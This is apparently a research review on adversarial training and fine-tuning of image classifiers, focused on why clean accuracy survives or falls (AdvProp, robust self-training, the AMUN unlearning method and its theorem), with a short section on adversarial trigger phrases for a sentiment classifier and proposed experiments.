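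The results were even better on the original photographs, where every kind of adversarial training beat ordinary training. But all five classifiers had trained on StyleGAN's versions of the photographs, so the originals were unfamiliar to them. The ordinary classifier scored 7.5 points lower on the originals than on StyleGAN's versions. Judging whether the method improves ordinary image recognition would require a comparison with a classifier trained on the original photographs.

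The weaker latent attack also gave higher clean accuracy than the stronger one, which may have made more of the labels wrong. A single StyleGAN generates all ten classes, so only the small limit on latent changes stops an attack from changing what the image shows.

### AdvProp and separate batch normalisation

Adversarial examples that lie off the data manifold can also improve clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) hypothesized that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, and that this mismatch causes most of the loss in clean accuracy.

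In their preliminary test, an EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image classifier, reached 78.2% on ImageNet after training only on adversarial examples, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. Fine-tuning on clean images for the last part of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, raising it by 3.3 points to about 81.5%. With the same schedule, the larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, slightly above the 84.5% it reached with ordinary training, so the adversarial examples had helped it somewhat.

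The main method, AdvProp, changes the network's batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale each internal feature using its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over a batch:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 on clean images and 1 on adversarial ones. A normalization layer that computes its statistics over equal numbers of both uses a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. It then maps an average clean image to −0.45 instead of 0, so later layers receive shifted inputs.

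AdvProp gives each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers:

1. Make adversarial copies of a clean batch by attacking the network with its auxiliary normalisation layers switched in.
2. Run the clean images through the main layers and the adversarial images through the auxiliary ones. All other weights are shared.
3. Add the two losses, using the correct labels for both, and update the network.
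4. After training, discard the auxiliary layers and use only the main ones.

The table shows ImageNet clean accuracy for ResNets of increasing depth.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Adversarial, without auxiliary layers | 73.5% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| AdvProp | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

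AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. It helped more on difficult images, including ImageNet-A's unaltered photographs, where accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) later re-implemented the method and reported that it raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points.

Clean and adversarial images do not always need separate layers. EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1% accuracy when the two shared every layer, 0.1 points below its accuracy with AdvProp. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because large networks can handle both kinds of image at once, and because their attack limit of 4 was mild compared with the 16 in earlier work. ResNet-200 still lost accuracy without separate layers, so size alone does not explain why EfficientNet-B7 did well without them.

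To measure the mismatch, they classified clean ImageNet images with the auxiliary layers in place of the main ones. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 73.7% for the smallest EfficientNet and from 85.2% to 83.3% for B7. This is good evidence that a network's internal features differ between clean and adversarial images, but weak evidence about the natural data distribution, because the measured gap varied with the network. Batch normalisation layers usually also learn a scale and a shift, so the gap may reflect what the auxiliary layers learned as well as the difference in statistics.

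Xie and colleagues also gave a third set of layers to clean images altered by standard data augmentation, such as rotation or shearing. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9% for the smallest network and stayed at 85.2% for B7. A slightly rotated photograph may well be a natural image, so the smallest network's gain suggests that images don't have to be unnatural for a network to benefit from separate layers.

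AdvProp shows that correctly labelled examples can help a classifier even when their features do not match those of clean images. So even if adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, training on them is not necessarily harmful.

### Too few training examples

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that clean accuracy can drop because there is too little data, even if every perturbation keeps its correct label and a perfect classifier exists. In their linear example with three inputs, the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$, and training picks the smallest weights that fit the data.

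Training on the single point (0, 0, 1), whose target is 1, gives the weights (0, 0, 1). The zero weight on $x_2$ is correct, but the weight on $x_1$ should be 1. Adding the point (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, changes the learned weights to (0.5, 0.5, 1), the smallest that fit both points. If the inputs have mean zero and are uncorrelated, with a variance of 1 for $x_1$ and 9 for $x_2$, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5.

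A correctly labeled example has made the model worse because it led the model to rely on an input that varies a lot in natural data. Adding another correctly labeled point, (1, −1, 0) with target 1, would set the weights to (1, 0, 1) and eliminate the error.

The CIFAR-10 results partly support this explanation. As Raghunathan and colleagues increased the number of labelled images, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank. They also tested robust self-training:

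1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions to label a large set of unlabelled images, in this case 500,000.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets, with a loss on the clean images as well.

Adding extra training images raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% for PGD training and from 84.0% to 89.7% for TRADES. Accuracy under attack also improved. However, ordinary training also improved with the same images, reaching 96.4%, so its lead over PGD training shrank by less than half, from 7.9 points to 4.6.

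For linear regression, they proved that, given unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never produces a model with higher clean error than the ordinary model it starts from. The method keeps the new model's predictions on natural inputs close to the ordinary model's, including any wrong ones. AMUN's labels also agree with the original model, but robust self-training does this on clean images, where most of the predictions are probably correct.

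*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) studies a staircase-shaped function and finds that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks with more samples, and that robust self-training removes most of it. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that more training data lowered both the clean and the robust test error of a large image model on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. More data usually helps ordinary training too, so the second result does not show that the gap closes.

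Adversarial training does not always lower clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, with rotations of up to 30 degrees. Clean accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training, and accuracy under a search over rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Training on random rotations and shifts, without selecting the worst, gave 95.1% clean accuracy. Rotations and shifts change pixel values much more than an ordinary attack does, but they resemble differences between real photographs. As with on-manifold training, the effect on clean accuracy seems to depend more on the kind of change than on its size.

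### Useful features and false labels

If non-robust features explain the loss of clean accuracy, more data would not help. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2018) formalize the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy in a toy model. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label $y$ (+1 or −1) 90% of the time, and many weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

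With 900 weak features and $\eta = 0.1$, their sum has a mean of 90 for one class and −90 for the other, with a standard deviation of 30. A classifier that uses this sum is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can reverse the mean of every weak feature, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. In this example, the robust classifier is therefore about ten percentage points less accurate on clean data, however much training data there is.

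Stutz and colleagues object that these are not proper adversarial examples, because the attack changes the true label. For a typical altered input, the weak features now favour the other class by a factor of $e^{18}$, or about 66 million. Even if the strong feature still supports the original label, it does so by a factor of only 9. The original label is now false under the toy distribution, and adversarial training teaches it to the model.

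The objection works for the toy model but is harder to apply to photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that people are accurate on both clean and slightly altered images, so a classifier that does well on both must exist. If the altered photograph has almost no probability under the natural distribution, natural data provide little evidence about its label, and researchers have to rely on human judgement. False labels are therefore a more plausible cause of lower clean accuracy when the attack limit is large or the image is already ambiguous. Yifei Min and colleagues (2020) proved that in a simple model with unlimited data, the loss of clean accuracy persists when perturbations are large enough to change the true target, but disappears when they are small.

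Images near the decision boundary seem to account for some of the drop in clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They identified correctly classified images that an attack could cause the model to misclassify with a change of only 0.8/255, and reduced the perturbations for those images alone. Robustness hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved with a suitable perturbation size. Reducing the perturbations for all the other images badly damaged robustness.

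Wang and colleagues conclude that full-strength attacks on near-boundary images complicate the decision boundary without helping the model learn anything useful. Some of these images may also be ambiguous to people, in which case a full-strength attack could make the original label doubtful. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but both suggest that a single perturbation limit for all images is too strong for some of them.

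### Features that become hard to learn

Adversarial training may also stop a model from learning some features at all. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, consider classes with two useful features each, such as a car's wheels and windows. In their example, 60% of the images show both features, 20% show only the first and 20% only the second.

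A network usually learns one feature first, which lets it classify 80% of the images correctly. Ordinary training then pushes it to learn the second feature, which corrects the other 20%. Under attack, the second feature may at first cause more errors than it corrects, because a newly learned feature is easy to disturb and gives the attacker another target.

Zhou and Pei illustrate this with chosen values. Before the network learns the second feature, it gives the correct class a probability of 52% on attacked images that show both features. Afterwards, this falls to 21%. Images that show only the second feature improve from 0% to 20%. The average change is

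$$0.6 \times (0.21 - 0.52) + 0.2 \times 0.20 \approx -0.15$$

so learning the feature makes the model worse by the measure that adversarial training optimises. The model may never learn it, and then it misclassifies clean images that show nothing else.

The conclusion depends on those values. If the second feature were less fragile, it would be worth learning. Zhou and Pei suggest using a normally trained model as a guide, since it has already learned both features. Its predictions can serve as training labels for the robust model if they are adjusted to make them easier to learn.

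These explanations are compatible. For example, more data could give a model enough examples of the second feature to make it worth learning, and non-robust features could account for any remaining gap.

### The trade-off during fine-tuning

Robustness and accuracy can also move in opposite directions when a model never trains on adversarial examples. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million ImageNet photographs. They used clean, correctly labelled images from several smaller datasets and compared seven fine-tuning methods, from updating every weight to updating only the final layer. They evaluated 231 models, attacking them at intervals during fine-tuning with PGD changes of up to 1/255.

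Robustness first rose along with clean accuracy, peaked within three epochs and then fell. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, several methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end of training.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model first uses fairly robust features from its earlier training, then learns non-robust features of the new data to gain the last few points of accuracy. The measurements fit this account but do not test it directly. Their mathematical argument is weaker. It implies that doubling the weight on every non-robust feature lets each one be less informative for the same accuracy, but doubling all the weights of a linear classifier leaves every prediction unchanged.

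They also fine-tuned models on one style of image, such as photographs, and tested them on others, such as sketches. Accuracy on the new styles closely followed clean accuracy, with no trade-off. Adversarial examples and sketches both differ from the fine-tuning data, but better clean accuracy helped only with sketches. Being outside the training distribution therefore can't alone explain why adversarial examples behave as they do.

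The balance depended on the fine-tuning method. BitFit, which updates only the bias terms (the constants added in each layer), did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Compacter, which adds small trainable modules around the attention layers, did best on two harder datasets.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of language models

Readers can see every word that an attack on text alters, whereas an attack on an image can change pixels invisibly. One common attack adds a short trigger phrase to the start of any input. Early methods for finding triggers often produced garbled phrases such as "zoning tapping fiennes".

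In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for triggers that read more naturally. They kept only common patterns of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and penalised phrases to which the language model GPT-2 assigned a low probability. They tested the triggers on a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

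| Sentences | No trigger | Earlier search method | More natural triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 91.0% | 8.6% | 4% |
| Negative | 89.3% | 9.3% | 12.1% |

Making the trigger phrases more natural did not consistently weaken the attack. Arockiaraj and colleagues then retrained the classifier repeatedly, adding new triggers to its training data each time. The classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%. They state that a good defence should also preserve accuracy on the original sentences, which has to be measured separately.

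The more natural triggers can also make the original labels false. One of the best was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A reader who sees this phrase at the start of a favourable review might reasonably call the whole text mixed or negative. If the training data still label it positive, the model learns to ignore words that are good evidence of a negative review, which could lower its accuracy on ordinary text. A garbled trigger is less likely to change the meaning, but it makes the input less like natural language.

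Arockiaraj and colleagues also summarise a 2019 study, *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. Nelson Liu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on small samples from several challenge sets, which are collections of examples that expose a model's weaknesses, and measured accuracy on both the challenge sets and the original data. Fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy on challenge examples that involved negation or misleading word overlap, but made little difference for spelling errors. For numerical reasoning and adversarial question answering, the models improved on the challenge set but lost accuracy on the original data. Numerical reasoning problems can be fluent text, so natural-sounding inputs with correct labels do not guarantee that fine-tuning will preserve accuracy on the original data.

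## Judging whether distribution membership explains the result

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues explain the surviving clean accuracy by saying that adversarial examples belong to the distribution the model has learned. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. For every input, a trained model assigns a probability to each label.
2. An adversarial example with the model's wrong label fits these probabilities, because the model already predicts that label.
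3. Training on such a pair does not contradict what the model has learned, so it raises the model's confidence without changing its performance.
4. The example is very close to its original image, so any shift in the decision boundary stays nearby.
5. Clean accuracy therefore survives. It falls with the control sets because they do contradict the model.

Steps 1 and 2 are true by construction. Steps 3 and 4 are claims about training, and they could be false.

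### Training on a model's own predictions

A model can change when it trains on labels it already predicts. For an input $x$ with the label $y'$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's scores is

$$q(\cdot \mid x) - e_{y'}$$

where $q$ is the model's list of label probabilities and $e_{y'}$ is a list with 1 for the label $y'$ and 0 for the others. If the model gives $y'$ a probability of 0.55, training pushes it towards 1.

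If the labels were random draws from $q$, the gradient would average zero, so training would not systematically change the model. This is true for any input, including random noise, so step 3 does not depend on the input being natural. AMUN, however, always uses the most probable label, so its pairs are not a fair sample from the model-imposed distribution.

The length of this gradient is between $1-q(y' \mid x)$ and $\sqrt{2}$ times that amount. It is at most 0.14 for a label with a probability of 0.9, and about 1 or more for a label with a probability of 0.001. Belonging to the model's distribution is therefore nearly the same property as having a low starting loss. With ten classes, the top label has a loss of at most 2.30, while a label with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9.

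### What the control sets varied

Sorting the fine-tuning sets by input and label shows what the control experiment can establish.

| | Label the model predicts | Label the model finds improbable |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | Clean baseline: accuracy holds | Adversarial or random wrong label: accuracy falls sharply |
| Altered photograph | Adversarial set: accuracy falls slightly to moderately | Different wrong label, or random noise with the adversarial label: accuracy falls sharply |

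The outcome depends mainly on the column, so the controls test agreement with the model. They can't test whether natural inputs matter because none of the sets contains unnatural-looking inputs.

The experiment with adversarial examples made on other networks distinguishes the effect of the model from that of the data more clearly. The table shows the clean accuracy that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured after unlearning with those examples and with examples from their FGSM variant.

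| Forget set and data available | Own PGD examples | Other networks' PGD examples | Own FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, with remaining data | 93.45% | 92.64% | 93.87% |
| 50%, with remaining data | 92.39% | 91.49% | 89.41% |
| 10%, without remaining data | 91.67% | 90.56% | 92.14% |
| 50%, without remaining data | 89.43% | 83.61% | 90.12% |

Adversarial examples from other networks lowered accuracy in every setting. In the hardest setting, they caused 582 additional errors on the 10,000 test images. These examples came from the same procedure and were presumably just as natural on average, so naturalness cannot account for the difference.

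Agreement between the stored labels and the model's predictions can explain the result. The new network still classifies some of the borrowed examples correctly, so their stored wrong labels are as improbable under that network as those in the control sets. This supports the paper's claim about the model-imposed distribution, but it supports an explanation based on starting loss equally well, because the examples that fail to transfer also start with a high loss.

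### Small updates

The two-dimensional example from earlier shows how low loss can limit the damage. Its classifier has the score $x_1 + 20x_2$, and natural inputs lie close to the line $x_2 = 0$. One gradient step on an input $x$ with the wrong label −1 changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, p\, x$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, +1. The table compares three inputs, with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1. The clean input (1, 0) starts with a score of 1.

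| Input labelled −1 | Standard deviations from the line | $p$ | Score of (1, 0) after one step | Steps until the model misclassifies (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.927 | 17 |
| (1, −0.06) | 6 | 0.45 | 0.955 | 31 |
| (1, −0.2) | 20 | 0.05 | 0.995 | 363 |

Fine-tuning on the least natural input harms clean accuracy the least. That input is so far past the decision boundary that the model is already 95% confident in the wrong label and has little left to learn from it.

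In this example, though, low loss only delays the misclassification of (1, 0). All three inputs eventually cause it, because a linear classifier cannot change its prediction at one point without changing it elsewhere. A deep network is more flexible, but many small updates over twenty epochs of fine-tuning could still add up to a large change.

Experiments on real networks also suggest that a high starting loss causes forgetting. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) fine-tuned AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet, to recognise bird species. The new task needed its own output layer, which started with random weights. ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.9% when they trained that layer alone before training the rest of the network, and to 42.5% when they skipped this warm-up, even though the bird photographs and labels were the same.

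An untrained output layer makes large errors, which cause large changes in the layers that both tasks share. But because the output layer is random, those changes are also poorly directed, so their size may not fully explain the lost accuracy. Li and Hoiem also cut the learning rate of the shared layers to a tenth, which raised final ImageNet accuracy only from 50.9% to 52.2%.

### Changes that stay local

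Step 4 of the argument offers a different explanation, in which accuracy survives because fine-tuning alters the model only near each example. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a formula for how training on one input changes a network's predictions for another. For an ordinary classifier, the same reasoning gives

$$\Delta z(x_o) \approx -\eta\, K(x_o, x_u)\,\big(q(\cdot \mid x_u) - e_{y'}\big)$$

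Here $x_u$ is the training input, $x_o$ is any other input, and $\Delta z(x_o)$ is the change in the scores at $x_o$. The matrix $K$ measures how much the two inputs' scores depend on the same weights in the same way. The factor on the right is the gradient described above, which is small when the model's prediction is already close to the label. Locality would mean that $K$ is small for most pairs of distant images.

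Locality alone cannot explain why the control sets did more harm. The control inputs are either the original photographs or points no further from them than the adversarial examples. If $K$ depended only on position, an update on any of these inputs would spread about equally far. In the two-dimensional example, $K$ is the product $x_o \cdot x_u$, which equals 1 when the clean input is paired with each of the three training inputs.

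In a deep network, $K$ could differ between a photograph and its adversarial copy because the attack changes which internal features are active. Measuring $K$ for both would show whether it does. Locality might also explain why the adversarial set did little harm in absolute terms, even if it doesn't explain the gap between sets.

The FGSM results also test whether closeness to the original images protects clean accuracy. For more than 96% of the images, the FGSM example was further from the original than the PGD example, often by a wide margin. If closeness protected accuracy, fine-tuning on FGSM examples should have lowered it more than fine-tuning on PGD examples. Instead, clean accuracy was slightly higher with FGSM in three of the four settings. In the fourth, which used the 50% forget set with the remaining data, accuracy was three points lower with FGSM and varied more between runs.

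However, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose new training settings for FGSM, and the models seem to have unlearned less. When the models unlearned the 10% forget set without the remaining data, the membership inference attack scored 56.58% after FGSM and 52.24% after PGD, where 50% means complete unlearning. For the 50% set, the scores were 54.54% and 52.60%. The researchers suggest that a distant adversarial example lets the model fit both it and the original without changing much. Higher clean accuracy may then reflect weaker unlearning, as it did for several rival methods.

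### Useful features in the perturbation

Non-robust features could also explain the result, because a perturbation that contains them would make the model's wrong label partly informative. The mislabelled controls either lack the perturbation or pair it with a different label, so their labels are not informative in this way. This explanation and low starting loss predict the same ranking of the fine-tuning sets.

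One reason to doubt that useful features are necessary is that AMUN's small perturbations may include many of the "adversarial bugs" that Crawford and colleagues identified. Their attack was targeted and used a different distance limit, however, so the share of such bugs in AMUN's data is unknown.

The other reason comes from a small experiment by Wallace. He gave random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a network until it fitted all of them, and made adversarial examples from the points. A new network trained only on these examples, with the wrong labels, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. Because the labels were random, the data had no general pattern that the perturbations could carry, so the new network must have recovered part of the first network's decision boundary. This is a single run in two dimensions,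 so it shows only that recovery without useful features is possible.

Examples without useful features may also be less stable during fine-tuning. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around them and found sharp minima, where a slight change to the input makes the loss rise steeply. The loss was about as flat around examples that use features of the data as it was around natural images. If changes to the weights have a similar effect, an example without useful features could start with a low loss, but its label could soon disagree with the model's prediction, as the control labels do.

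### The theorem

The AMUN paper includes a theorem about how close one fine-tuning step brings a model to one retrained without the forgotten image. The original parameters are $\theta_o$, the fine-tuned ones $\theta'$ and the retrained ones $\theta_u$. With $\ell_\theta(x, y)$ for the loss on input $x$ with label $y$, the theorem states that

$$\|\theta' - \theta_u\|^2 \leq \|\theta_o - \theta_u\|^2 + \frac{2}{\beta}\,(L\delta - C)$$

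$$C = \ell_{\theta_o}(x', y) + \ell_{\theta'}(x', y') - \ell_{\theta_u}(x, y) - \ell_{\theta_u}(x', y')$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the image $x$ and its adversarial copy $x'$, $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the input, and $\beta$ bounds how fast the gradient changes with the parameters. If $C$ is larger than $L\delta$, the step always moves the model closer to the retrained one.

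The proof assumes that:

- the loss is a convex function of the parameters, meaning that it has no separate valleys;
- the original and retrained models have almost no loss on their own training data;
- fine-tuning consists of a single gradient step, with a learning rate of $1/\beta$, to forget one image.

A ResNet-18's loss is not convex, and AMUN takes many steps on thousands of images, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the experiments. It can still suggest what might matter in practice.

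Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues infer from it that AMUN should work better when adversarial examples are close to their originals and greatly raise the loss on the correct label. The proof gives little support for this. Because the original model has almost no loss on $x$, its loss on $x'$ with the correct label can be at most about $L\delta$. Subtracting that loss from $L\delta$ therefore leaves a quantity that is never negative, and the proof still works without it:

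$$\|\theta' - \theta_u\|^2 \leq \|\theta_o - \theta_u\|^2 + \frac{2}{\beta}\big(\ell_{\theta_u}(x, y) + \ell_{\theta_u}(x', y') - \ell_{\theta'}(x', y')\big)$$

This tighter bound contains neither the distance nor the strength of the attack. It guarantees progress only if the retrained model's combined loss on the image and its adversarial copy is lower than the fine-tuned model's loss on the copy alone. This condition is hard to meet because the fine-tuned model has just trained on the copy and the original model already predicted its label.

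Transferability still matters in the tighter bound because the retrained model must also predict the wrong label for $x'$. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis says transferability and the limit $L$ are the two factors that govern AMUN's performance, but only transferability remains a factor under the theorem's own assumptions.

Neither version limits the drop in clean accuracy. The proof assumes that the loss on all the other training images is zero after the step, but clean accuracy depends on how the step affects those images. The inequality holds without this assumption because losses can't be negative, but it then allows the loss on those images to rise by any amount. The paper leaves a bound on lost accuracy to future work.

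### A model's own labels on noise

If agreement with the model is what matters, fine-tuning a model on its own labels should be fairly harmless even when the inputs are unnatural. Nobody has reported testing this for AMUN, but research on forgetting has long used a related method, pseudorehearsal. It mixes artificial inputs, labelled by the old network, into the training data for a new task.

Accounts differ on how well pure noise prevented forgetting in Robins's original 1995 work. *Pseudorehearsal in value function approximation* (2017) reports that it almost completely eliminated forgetting. *Continuous learning of spiking networks trained with local rules* (2021) calls the work a partial success and adds that noise fails for deep convolutional networks because its structure is too different from that of real images.

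The choice of noise seems to matter. Suri and Yeturu (2020), in *Pseudo Rehearsal using non photo-realistic images*, trained a network with one hidden layer on clothing pictures and then on handwritten digits. To protect its accuracy on clothing, they bred artificial images:

1. Start with a population of random images.
2. Keep the quarter to which the network gives the highest probability of belonging to a chosen class.
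3. Combine and randomly alter these to make the next generation, and repeat until every image scores highly.
4. Fit normal distributions to the results and sample more images from them.

The bred images looked like random noise, yet mixing them into the digit training preserved almost all of the network's accuracy on clothing. Mixing in ordinary random images was little better than no rehearsal. New networks trained only on the bred images reached 81% accuracy on real clothing pictures, compared with 91% for networks trained on the real ones.

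Rehearsal data therefore didn't need to look natural, at least in this small network. But rehearsal data must meet a harder requirement than AMUN's examples, because they have to preserve what the model has learned while training on other data changes it. A fine-tuning set can be harmless just because it barely changes the model. The failure of ordinary noise as rehearsal data therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning on noise alone would do harm.

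More natural inputs do help when a new network has to learn everything from the labels. In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) trained new networks on images unrelated to CIFAR-10 to match the label probabilities of a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 83.0% accurate. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images. In the balanced sets, the original classifier predicted each class about equally often.

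| Images | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, unbalanced | 14.4% | 47.5% |
| Random noise, balanced | 31.3% | 67.4% |
| Computer-generated scenes, balanced | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| House numbers and varied photographs, balanced | 64.9% | 79.2% |

Training on the original CIFAR-10 images gave 81.8% accuracy. Nayak and colleagues conclude that transfer improves as the images get closer to the original data manifold. Yet without augmentation, balancing the noise more than doubled the accuracy from training on it, and augmentation doubled it again. Much of the reason noise did poorly was therefore that it covered so few of the classifier's decisions.

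The order can reverse when the two networks start from the same weights. Li and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits, with extra outputs that played no part in the training. They then trained a second network to match only those extra outputs on random noise. The second network classified 75.16% of real digits correctly when it started from the same random weights as the first, and 9.52%, no better than guessing, when it didn't. Training the second network on real digits instead of noise worked less well.

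Their explanation is that noise exercises more of the shared weights. The theory behind this explanation is exact only for a single training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the updates in the same kind of training over many steps and found that they stayed weakly but consistently aligned with updates that would teach the digits.

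Fine-tuning is closer to this case than to Nayak and colleagues' experiments, because the model starts from the weights that produced its labels. This suggests that confidently labelled noise would do little harm to an image classifier, but that is a guess, because the evidence comes from networks with a single hidden layer. In their reply to Wallace, Engstrom and colleagues also cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise alone.

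### Old labels on new photographs

Learning without Forgetting, the method that Li and Hoiem proposed, uses a model's own labels on real photographs:

1. Run the old network on the new task's images and record its label probabilities for the old task.
2. Add an output layer for the new task and train it alone.
3. Train the whole network to give the correct new labels while still giving the recorded old ones.

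The recorded labels can be nonsense, because a network trained only on ImageNet's classes can only label a handwritten digit as some mixture of animals and objects. The table shows AlexNet's ImageNet accuracy after it learned each new task. Its accuracy was about 57% beforehand.

| New task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the old network's labels | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (PASCAL VOC) | 55.3% | 56.2% | 53% |
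| Bird species | 50.9% | 54.7% | 62% |
| Handwritten digits | 47.0% | 49.8% | 28% |

The old labels reduced forgetting in all three cases, so labels can protect a model without being correct. They helped least with the digits, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. The old labels may therefore protect better when the inputs are closer to the original data, though the digits also caused the most forgetting to begin with.

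### Wrong labels on natural photographs

Wallace's main experiment and one of AMUN's controls both use unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs with wrong labels. A new network learned from Wallace's set, but fine-tuning on AMUN's caused catastrophic forgetting. Only Wallace's labels were a network's predictions for the photographs themselves, which fits the idea that wrong labels are useful or harmless when they agree with a model. But Wallace's network started from random weights and could only improve, whereas AMUN's started at about 94.5% accuracy, which could fall a long way.

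A direct comparison would fine-tune Wallace's original network, which had 63.1% clean accuracy, on photographs it misclassifies, labeled with its wrong predictions. A control set would shuffle those labels among the same photographs, excluding any that became correct. Both sets would have the same natural inputs and nearly the same mix of labels. If accuracy stayed near 63% with the predicted labels but collapsed with the shuffled ones, the adversarial perturbation could not be essential to the result.

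### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The remaining explanations make different predictions about some fine-tuning sets that nobody seems to have tried. In the table, "membership" means the label is the model's top prediction, whatever its probability. Each entry gives the expected harm to clean accuracy compared with the ordinary adversarial set or, in the second row, with the top label.

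| Change to the fine-tuning set | Membership | Small updates | Local changes | Useful features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the examples further past the boundary | Same | Less | More | Less |
| Where two wrong labels nearly tie, use the less probable one | More | Same | Same | Same |
| Use Nakkiran's examples, matched for confidence and distance | Same | Same | Same | More |
| Use clean photographs with wrong labels, but scale down the updates | More | Same | Same | More |
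| Use noise that the model labels just as confidently | Same | Same | Less | More |

Pushing examples past the decision boundary is the easiest of these tests to run. A researcher can make versions of each photograph for which the model assigns the wrong label a probability of 51%, 70%, 90% and 99%. If the harm to clean accuracy falls as the model's confidence in the wrong label rises, low loss matters more than closeness.

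A near-tie between two labels helps separate the effect of distribution membership from the effect of loss. Suppose an attack turns a dog photograph into an input that the model gives a 46% chance of being a cat and a 44% chance of being a truck. Both labels are wrong and their losses are almost equal (0.78 and 0.82), but only "cat" is the model's prediction. If fine-tuning with one label reduced clean accuracy much more than fine-tuning with the other, that would show that being the top prediction matters in itself.

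To match a set of clean photographs for loss, an experiment has to scale each example's update at every step, because the losses diverge during training. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the clean input's update by 0.62 gives it the same effect on the score of (1, 0) as the update from (1, −0.06). If scaled updates on mislabelled photographs still ruined a deep network, small updates could not be the explanation.

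The noise set is the most direct test of whether inputs need to be natural. The images could come from Salvatore and colleagues' procedure, which starts from noise and follows the gradient until the model is confident. They should match the adversarial set in class balance and confidence. The running averages in the batch normalisation layers should stay frozen, because noise would shift them. A second set, with the same noise images but shuffled labels, would show how much of any harm comes from labels that differ from the model's predictions.

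A test using the examples borrowed from other networks would take less computation, since the attacks have already been run. A researcher could separate the examples that fool the new network from those that don't, then fine-tune on equal numbers of each. If the extra harm came only from examples that failed to transfer, agreement with the model would explain the drop from 89.43% to 83.61%. The researcher could then compare the examples that do transfer with the network's own examples, matched by starting loss, to see whether any difference remained.
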